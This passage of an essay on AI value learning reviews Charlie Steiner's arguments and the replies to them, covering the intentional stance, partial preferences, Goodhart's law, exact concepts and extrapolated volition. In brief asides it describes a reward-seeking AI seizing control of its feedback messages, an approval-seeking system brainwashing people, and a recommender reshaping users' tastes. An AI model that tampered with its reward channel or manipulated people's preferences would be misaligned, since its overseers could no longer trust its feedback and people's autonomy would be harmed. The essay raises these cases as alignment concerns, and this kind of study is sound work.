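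This answers the charge of self-contradiction. A person can object to a plan without believing that their objection follows from an exact inner ranking of all possible worlds. The commenter accepted that there is no such ranking to read from someone's physical state, at least without a lot more psychology and philosophy, but thought some of Steiner's difficulties were manageable. If wants change over time, the machine can use the wants people have now. If people have several models of themselves, the brain presumably weighs them somehow, and researchers could study how. The commenter agreed that the limited range in which such models apply was a serious problem, but one that exists independently of value learning.

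The commenter also argued that we can't predict people well without treating them as agents. Someone who models humans as complicated thermostats won't predict that one of them will write an essay defending that model. We can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random chess player, even though we can't play as well as he does, because we know that he wants to win and is able to. Steiner suggested a model in which several psychological parts, which sometimes conflict and sometimes reinforce each other, together fill the role that "wants" have in an agent model. The commenter replied that such a model might work for yourself but not for people smarter than you. This is a good reason to keep talking about wants, but it doesn't show that there is only one correct list of them, and Kasparov's desire to win at chess is an unusually clear case.

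### Strawberries and the artificial intentional stance

If wants exist only within a certain way of describing people, a machine that learns people's wants must also learn that way of describing them. In the summer of 2019 Steiner called this the problem of the artificial intentional stance.

Suppose you want an AI system to work out that you want to eat a strawberry. Steiner thinks the system can't just build the most accurate model of the world it can and then add a rule that you are a special object with desires, because the intentional stance is "sort of infectious". When a person thinks about you wanting a strawberry, they think of the strawberry as something people can pick up, buy or eat, rather than combining a psychological description of you with a biochemical description of the fruit. Steiner connects this with the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of affordances, the actions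 that an object makes available to someone. A door affords opening and locking, though an experienced thief may see ways to get round it. So the system needs a model of the whole world in terms of what people can do with it.

Steiner saw the same gap in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine and a person work towards a goal that only the person knows at the start. The method assumes that an agent produces the machine's data, but the entire universe produces it. A machine that can model only part of the universe might pick a part that doesn't correspond to a human being.

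Rewarding such a system for accurate prediction pushes it back towards its own best model of the world, but the artificial intentional stance is supposed to differ from that model. Rewarding accuracy with limited computation looks better, since people may use the intentional stance because it is efficient. But Steiner doubts that this leads to a unique answer, because the psychological models people use have changed over history. An efficient model might also be unlike the ones humans use. He concludes that the system needs information from humans about how they understand each other. Its model must have enough detail to be useful, but not so much that it stops describing people in terms of beliefs and desires.

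He ended by promising to consider whether one could solve AI safety by giving GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the prompt "Q: What does the human want? A:". Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions like that in everyday cases. Steiner worried about more than the quality of the answer, because he thought a system could hold a good conversation without taking the intentional stance towards people.

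Steiner later examined a more elaborate scheme: training a system to represent sentences and states of the world in the same internal form, then telling it to bring about "human values satisfied". He hoped language would keep the system's concepts close to ours. An image classifier may learn to recognise dogs by the texture of their fur and then fail on a hairless dog, and a system trained on examples of human values could make the same kind of mistake. Steiner thought language might help with everyday wants, such as "Charlie wants to go to the gym", but doubted that the system would model people in the way they want to be modelled. A commenter pointed out that a system rewarded for receiving the message "you did what we wanted" would do best by taking control of the messages. Steiner agreed this was a serious problem, though he thought parts of the training would work against it.

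### Shah's question

Treating agency as a useful description does not explain why the description is useful. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defended a view of agents close to Dennett's. Later that year, Rohin Shah mostly agreed with it as an account of what people mean by agency, but thought it could not support arguments about the danger of AI. Those arguments predict that a system will do something new and disastrous when people deploy it, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system reliably, Shah wanted to know why it does. People have tested such predictions only in situations that did not involve human extinction, and he asked why they should hold in one that does. An answer would have to rely on other evidence, such as the system's internal mechanism, trends in the data, or what its training tends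 to produce.

jbkjr replied that one could require an intentional description to work in new situations as well as familiar ones. You would want such a description to follow the real causes of the behaviour closely, which means making further assumptions about how the system works. These assumptions would add to the intentional stance, which would still explain what "agent" means. Shah agreed with all of this.

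The point also applies to Steiner's account of people. We know when "it wants the house warm" will fail as a description of the thermostat because we know about the sensor and the vents, but Steiner doesn't identify the regularities that make people predictable.

### Where the train lines part

At the end of the March post, Steiner asks whether these stories about human desires will fail when a machine searches a vast range of possible environments for the one that suits them best. He answers "Yes" and, for the reasons, refers readers to Scott Alexander, with whom he had disagreed in February. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) begins with the statistical observation that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. The word "strong" is useful for comparing Mike Tyson with an 80-year-old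 woman, but less useful for comparing him with another champion.

Alexander thinks happiness is similar. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. A child learns the word from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, but these don't determine which ingredient the word refers to. Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts without noticing. Both will say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but they may disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

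Alexander argues that moral theories diverge much further. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But given unlimited power, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, which a religious believer would find abominable. Alexander compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split, with the Red Line going to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. By his own intuitions, he should follow all the lines at once, so every destination beyond West Oakland seems awful to him.

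This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's 2015 post, in which an extreme case was supposed to expose a person's hidden algorithm. The child in his later essay will have an opinion about Finland and Costa Rica if someone asks her, and Alexander guesses that it comes from random variation in how she learned the word. Her answer may be sincere and stable, but it would reflect an accident of her learning that made no difference before. Steiner could accept that an extreme case sometimes amplifies something already in a person and still doubt that it shows what the person values.

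Under the LessWrong copy of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a commenter objected that someone with no real moral system should be indifferent to these futures, and asked where the disgust would come from. Another commenter, gjm, answered that people have immediate reactions of approval and disapproval, and form their moral judgements by reflecting on them. The reactions can be strong even when reflection leads to no verdict. This seems right, and it means we can't infer a complete set of values from strong feelings about extreme cases.

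A third commenter took Alexander's essay as a reason to stay on the shared track. The commenter thought no morality is independent of the world it operates in, so anyone who proposes one should describe the worlds in which it works and how to remain in them. Steiner instead thought that people may have to travel beyond the shared track, but that asking which train they Really Wanted won't help when the lines part, and that possible solutions will be "contingent and sometimes messy".

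### The Optimal Meal

Later in 2019 Steiner wrote a parable about making such a choice. You ask your friends to design the best possible meal. One proposes a modernist dinner of 30 courses, each a new adventure, and another proposes a big bowl of beef stew with fresh bread and vegetables. Both are clearly better than going home to cold pizza, but you can't tell which you prefer. Your answer would depend on your mood, how someone phrased the question, and which side of the bed you got up on. So you call your mother, who listens, thinks for a bit and suggests the 30 courses. You have a wonderful time.

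Your "better" may be a partial ordering, in which some pairs of meals are neither ranked nor equally good. An unranked pair differs from a tie because a small improvement to one option would break a tie. If the two dinners were exactly equal, adding a free glass of good wine to the stew would make it better than the 30 courses, but many people would still be unable to choose. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires a total ordering, in which any two options are either equally good or one is better. Someone with only a partial ordering therefore doesn't have the single utility function that ambitious value learning looks for. We can sometimes represent such a person by a set of utility functions instead, and call one option better than another only when every function in the set agrees.

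A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested adjusting the functions in such a set so that they roughly agree about ordinary life, then having the machine pick the option whose worst score is highest. If carrying on as usual is an option, the machine should not choose anything that any function scores as much worse. The method is cautious, but a single function that gives every change a low score could block improvements that all the others score highly. Someone must also decide which functions belong in the set.

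In Steiner's example, your mother makes an ordinary choice between good options, and you accept it because you trust her. He thinks you would misunderstand what she did if you thanked her for working out what you really wanted. To him, a well-designed AI system would be in the same position when deciding what to do with the universe. No choice would be uniquely right, so the system should be an authority whose choice people can accept as good enough. Such trust would require a good record on easier problems, but he doesn't think that would be enough.

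Some readers thought there was a fact for the machine to find, because if two copies of you ate the two meals, one would probably be happier. Another commenter replied that one copy might be happier and the other more satisfied, and that the meal you enjoy more while eating might not be the one you remember more fondly a year later. A different reader said that you don't understand your own values well enough. The parable can't rule this out, because a person who doesn't know their preference hesitates much like a person who has none. But learning more about the food would normally help the first person, though it may not help the second.

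One reader accepted that neither meal need be best but saw no need for an authority, since you could just pick one and your mother only makes that easier. Steiner agreed about the meal but thought an AI system could be different. Your mother does no thinking that you couldn't do yourself, whereas an AI system might have to work hard even to find the options, and people might be unable to check its decisions. The parable is least reassuring here, because you already knew that both dinners were better than cold pizza. If the system's plans are too complicated for people to judge, they also have to trust it that those plans are better than the alternative.

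Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view of ethics in 2019. He uses "moral indefinability" for the claim that no ethical theory can give acceptable answers to every dilemma while also being as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as we would like. For instance, most people think that killing children is terrible but that not having any is fine. They also think that human extinction would be terrible whether caused by deaths or by a lack of births. It is hard to find one simple principle that fits both sets of judgments.

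Ngo's main reason is that evolution, under many and sometimes conflicting pressures, gave people intuitive responses to certain kinds of situation rather than a complete procedure for making decisions. He also notes that concepts such as "table" have no exact boundary, and expects the same of contentment or boredom. Some philosophers hope to make morality precise by asking what an idealised version of a person would conclude after long reflection. Ngo replies that there are many ways to idealise someone, leading to very different beliefs, and that the idealised person might agree with him. One reader suggested picking one of the possible end points, since most people would probably be fine with it, which is close to what Steiner's diner does.

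These arguments won't persuade someone who thinks there are moral facts independent of what people want. Alexander says his problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality has to do with our conception of it. He tells anyone who disagrees to "just do the thing that's actually ethical". Ngo suspects the underlying disagreement is about whether moral claims are more like facts or tastes. If they are like tastes, he writes, moral indefinability is no stranger than the lack of a principled theory of exactly which foods he enjoys.

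## 2021 to 2026: where descriptions of values stop working, and the case for more exact values

In 2019 Steiner had no way to find where a description of what someone wants stops working. He took up the problem in a series of posts that he began in 2021 and later rewrote.

### Values as gas laws

Steiner compares a value to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by treating its molecules as points that don't attract each other. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the law is accurate to within about half a percent. If we squeeze the same gas into half a litre, the law gives a pressure of about 50 bar, while an equation that accounts for the molecules' size and attraction gives about 40.

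The law isn't meant to explain everything about a gas. Similarly, "Charlie prefers two bananas to one" can predict some of what Charlie does without being part of a complete theory of him. Steiner thinks we have many small laws like this for people, "but no Theory of Everything".

He calls a preference competent if treating someone as an agent with that preference is very useful for predicting them. If a person would answer differently after reading the arguments about bananas in another order, their preference is less competent, whatever they say about it. By this standard, the philosophers' ratings of Switch, which changed by a full point depending on the order of the stories, were less competent than their ratings of Push.

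Steiner suggests measuring competence as bits of predictive usefulness minus bits of model complexity. He gives no figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose one model gives Charlie an even chance of choosing one banana or two, while another gives a 90% probability that he will choose two, and he does so 90% of the time. Recording his choices takes about 0.53 fewer bits per choice with the second model. If stating the preference takes 20 bits, the second model's competence is about 33 bits over 100 choices, but about −9 over 20. The score therefore depends on the period we want to predict. It also depends on the language we write the models in.

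The model that predicts someone best for its size might not include wants at all, so Steiner considers only "agent-shaped" models, a class he admits he can't define. He also separates competence from importance, because people can care deeply about something they are unsure how to apply. Scoring models this way may not settle hard cases, such as whether a reluctant addict wants heroin, because either answer can fit all the data.

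For such cases Steiner relies on meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should be inferred, described or reconciled. For example, many people would rather a machine didn't treat their addiction as a real preference. The machine has to learn these meta-preferences from people too, using some initial way of interpreting them, and Steiner accepts that this is circular.

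### Where the models disagree

One way to mark a model's domain of validity is to attach a warning to it, such as a speed limit on Newton's mechanics. Steiner prefers to build many reasonable models of a person, look for the region where they broadly agree, and trust them less as they diverge. He cares mainly about agreement on preferences, because two models could predict the same behaviour in every case and still disagree about what the person wants.

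This partly fills the gap in his 2019 argument, since we can use it to find a limit without an exact theory of value to compare against. But models that share a mistake will agree where they are all wrong, as eighteenth-century physicists would have agreed about gravity near a very dense star. Steiner can't describe such a mistake about values as a failure to match someone's True Values, so he would have to point to another model that the person would accept and that disagrees with the rest. A lot therefore depends on which models we count as reasonable.

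He uses a meal to explain the danger of leaving the domain. Nine models of your tastes rate the meal 2 out of 10, and a tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose the alternative is a familiar meal that all ten models rate 7.

| Way of combining the ratings | Strange meal | Familiar meal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 |
| Median | 2 | 7 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | about −198 | 7 |

The mean favours the strange meal because of one model, while the other two rules favour the familiar one. Steiner proposes giving pessimistic models more weight than optimistic ones, or even penalising variation on the high side. But that penalty can rule out a meal that no model rates below the familiar one. If nine models rated a meal 7 and the tenth rated it 1,000, its mean minus one standard deviation would be about −192. Giving pessimistic ratings extra weight doesn't cause this problem. All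 these rules also require a 7 to mean the same in every model, and Steiner lists comparisons between different models among his unsolved problems.

### Caution and ordinary risk aversion

Steiner thinks this sort of caution makes sense only if no single model is the true one. If one of the ten models were correct and we didn't know which, he says, we should update our probabilities on the evidence and take the weighted average. Uncertainty about the rules of chess is like this, because looking them up would settle it. But if he is unsure whether he cares about the suffering of fish, learning everything about fish might not settle it, since he could still model himself in several ways.

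He is right if the ratings are utilities in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense. Those numbers already include the person's attitude to risk, so a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 outweighs a certain 7. Ratings of how much you will enjoy a meal don't include it. Suppose exactly one model predicts your enjoyment correctly, and each extra point of enjoyment matters less than the one before. If a meal's value is the natural logarithm of its rating, the strange meal averages 1.31 and the familiar one 1.95. If it is the square root, the strange meal averages 4.44 and the familiar one 2.65. So strong enough risk aversion can justify avoiding the strange meal even if there is one true model.

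Steiner's later post *Rabin’s Paradox* (2024) makes his claim harder to defend. In one experiment, about 90% of undergraduates turned down a coin flip to win $11 or lose $10. If someone would refuse a flip to win $110 or lose $100 however rich they were, purely because extra money matters less and less to them, they would also have to refuse a flip to win $1 billion or lose $1,000.

Such caution must therefore have another source, and Steiner partly defends it. You can think of your possible future selves as a population, and want most of them to be well off rather than want a high average "driven by a few outliers". He adds that most loss aversion isn't worth defending. But the strange meal's average is also driven by an outlier. If we may depart from the average for a coin flip, which involves no doubt about which model of the person is true, we may also do so when we are unsure which set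 of True Values is correct.

Believing in True Values doesn't make the average an easy choice either. Beckstead and Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020) that every theory of uncertain prospects has an unpleasant feature: it is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory risks great gains for something enormous, however long the odds. A timid theory gives up gains, however great, to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Averaging ratings that have no upper limit is reckless, because one model in a million could determine the result if its rating were high enough.

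The two kinds of uncertainty still differ, because enough evidence about a single true model would remove the reason for caution, but it might never reconcile ten acceptable models.

### Goodhart's law without True Values

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracked what you want tends to stop tracking it once you optimise for it. Steiner's example is dolphin trainers who rewarded their dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought from the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. We can easily see what went wrong because "the trainers want a clean pool" predicts the trainers' behaviour far better than "the trainers want lots of small pieces of rubbish".

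People who apply Goodhart's law to value learning usually compare what a machine has learned with a person's True Values. On this view, any small difference becomes dangerous once the machine optimises hard enough. In Steiner's restatement, making the world extremely good according to one interpretation of human values often makes it bad according to others that used to agree with it. We can look for such disagreement without knowing anyone's True Values.

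In *Goodhart*, the last post in the series, Steiner denies that there is an "indescribable heavenworld" hidden in the conditions where the models disagree. He thinks the notion of human preferences breaks down there, and that this is bad. His claim about the breakdown follows if preferences exist only as parts of our models of people, but it gives no independent reason to believe that they do.

A commenter on the first post made a similar complaint, agreeing that no simple model of a person as an agent fits perfectly but saying that Steiner needed to show that none comes close. Steiner had listed choices an observer has to make, such as which physical system to treat as the person and what to do about inconsistencies. Those choices make values hard to infer, but they don't show that there are none. The commenter added that if optimising a measure goes wrong even when True Values exist, their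 absence can only make things worse.

Steiner replied that he was mostly criticizing the habit of assuming that people have a utility function and judging an AI system by it. He agreed that he needed to make his claim clearer. Later in the series he returned to a better argument from 2019, that even someone who knew the exact state of his brain could give several acceptable accounts of what he wants. Someone who believes in True Values will reply that one of these accounts is correct and the others only look acceptable.

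Another commenter didn't mind if values varied with the environment. They might want apples in the ancestral environment, Doritos in the modern one and simulated wafers in a transhuman future. A machine could check which environment the person was in or, if it controlled the environment, provide the one they preferred. Steiner answered that people aren't consistent even within one environment, so dividing life into smaller parts leaves the same problem in each part.

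### Wentworth's exact concepts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks a concept often looks messy only because nobody has yet found the right way to define it. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), he introduced the term "True Name" for a mathematical formulation that survives heavy optimisation. A good example is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose an engineer wants a device's stray radio signal to reveal nothing about the data inside, and makes sure the two are uncorrelated. If the data are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is their square, the correlation is zero, but a signal of 0 still reveals that the data are 0. Requiring zero mutual information would rule out this leak and any other.

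Steiner agreed that AI designers will need some concepts like this, but doubted that there is a neat formula even for picking out which of a person's intuitions to treat as values. Wentworth replied that what makes a nail valuable is complicated, but a competitive market in which makers have reputations reliably produces valuable nails, and such a market has an exact mathematical description. Steiner objected that a nail factory's revenue is a good guide to quality only in a world close to ours. Wentworth said he had meant the whole market, and that the mathematics can also be used to predict when it will fail, for instance if a factory owner is clever enough to get around it. Physicists can also predict where modern effective theories will fail, but we still can't do this for descriptions of values.

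Steiner then put the disagreement in terms of compression. Suppose we can compress a billion bits of data to 100 million. A few simple rules might account for most of the compression. Or they might account for some of it, slightly less simple rules for more, and so on. Or most of the compression might require large, tangled programs whose output changes completely if you alter a few bits. Wentworth thought the comparison was basically correct. He expects to find simple structure more often than most people do, partly because he was sure as an undergraduate that biology was inherently messy and later decided he had been completely wrong.

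A third participant in the discussion explained why values might differ from nails and cells. Even if we knew exactly how a brain produces its preferences, we would still have to decide what a machine should do when those preferences conflict. Telling the machine to do whatever the person will approve of afterwards would permit it to brainwash them. This seems to me the best reply to Wentworth, because an exact theory of how people come to want things doesn't by itself settle how a machine should handle those conflicts.

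Wentworth doesn't claim to have an exact definition of values. In a later essay, *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, he calls the phrase "human values" a placeholder, "a box which I hope and expect to fill in later".

He too uses a gas as an example. After a short time, he argues, a gas's energy, volume and number of particles contain everything that could help a human, an alien or a superintelligence predict its motion. He infers that these concepts come from the gas and not from the observer's mind. A critic replies that even the standard reduction of thermodynamics to the motion of molecules requires the observer to choose which microscopic arrangements to treat as the same, and to add an assumption about the early universe.

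For example, suppose we mix half a mole each of two isotopes of neon at the same temperature and pressure. An engineer who treats them as one gas records no change in entropy, while someone who needs to separate them records an increase of about 5.8 joules per kelvin. Both are right for their purposes. Wentworth could say that physics determines the answer once we have chosen which differences matter, but people often disagree about that choice when it comes to values.

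### Extrapolating what people want

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher writing as So8res (2022), argued in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* that the builders of very powerful AI systems should hand the future to a process that allows for moral growth, rather than lock in their own moral opinions or those of any present society. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

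Steiner objected that no process is neutral. People who reflect from different starting points may reach different conclusions, and choosing a process already expresses our values. He thinks this is fine as long as we admit it.

A commenter defending Soares agreed that no procedure is free of values, but thought it was an open empirical question how many of the choices would be arbitrary from a human point of view. The commenter guessed that few or none would be where the stakes are high, because human brains are very similar and people's morals have converged a lot even though their lives now differ greatly from their ancestors'. The commenter expected people to agree about slavery, and thought that those who disagreed about ice cream could live differently.

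Steiner was thinking more about different ways of extrapolating the same people's values than about differences between people. He thought many of these ways would be about equally good, like the two dinners in his parable, though some would be bad. If so, choosing arbitrarily between the good ones might not matter much. To show that the choice matters, Steiner would need an example of reasonable methods that disagree about something as serious as slavery, and he didn't give one.

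Another commenter suggested that we might learn what goodness is the way zoologists learned what tigers are, by studying examples. Steiner replied that people use "tiger" in slightly different ways without much trouble. He said their moral views might also settle into one region, but it would be a mistake to conclude that everyone should move to its centre.

### New cases and changing preferences

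Steiner wants AI systems to be cautious about moving the world outside the conditions where models of people agree. A commenter on *Goodhart* pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner had already said he would trust a good system to look at strange situations and "not go there", but that doesn't help if there is no familiar option.

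His own definition suggests a better answer, because models can agree about something nobody has experienced. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. De Font-Reaulx has never met this person but is confident that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom tonight, because it would threaten their health. On this account, values have a rational structure that lets us work out new ones from those we already know.

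De Font-Reaulx defines the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. If being vaccinated has no intrinsic value to her, its value is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she were already immune, being vaccinated would have a value of 0. A machine that recorded that Miriam likes being vaccinated, but not why, could not predict this change.

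The method also explains how we know that people would want to avoid a catastrophe unlike any in history. It works less well where people's basic values conflict or are unclear, because the calculation takes those values as given. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation as how they would judge an outcome if they encountered it, which assumes that such a judgement exists. Steiner could accept the method for scorpions and flu but still doubt that it gives a single answer about a universe full of rats on heroin.

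Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the idea that people store preferences and simply reveal them when they choose. They review evidence that people's preferences depend on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price the options, and that choosing can change how much they like each option. Choosing has this effect most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. They also say that abstract values, such as security and benevolence, persist relatively well. On this evidence, people construct some preferences more than others, which fits Steiner's idea that competence comes in degrees.

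It also raises a problem for his test, because a recommendation system could change someone's tastes until every model of them agreed. The agreement would then reflect the system's influence. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI systems change preferences, so that the changes are free of manipulation and the person would accept them on reflection. Steiner would presumably treat these requirements as meta-preferences, but he would have to make sure that the system had not produced those too.

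Steiner has kept to his view. In December 2022 he called talk of "the human's utility function" junk food for alignment research, and he later wrote that he still endorsed the series on Goodhart's law. In April 2025 his LessWrong profile still described him as thinking and writing independently about value learning.
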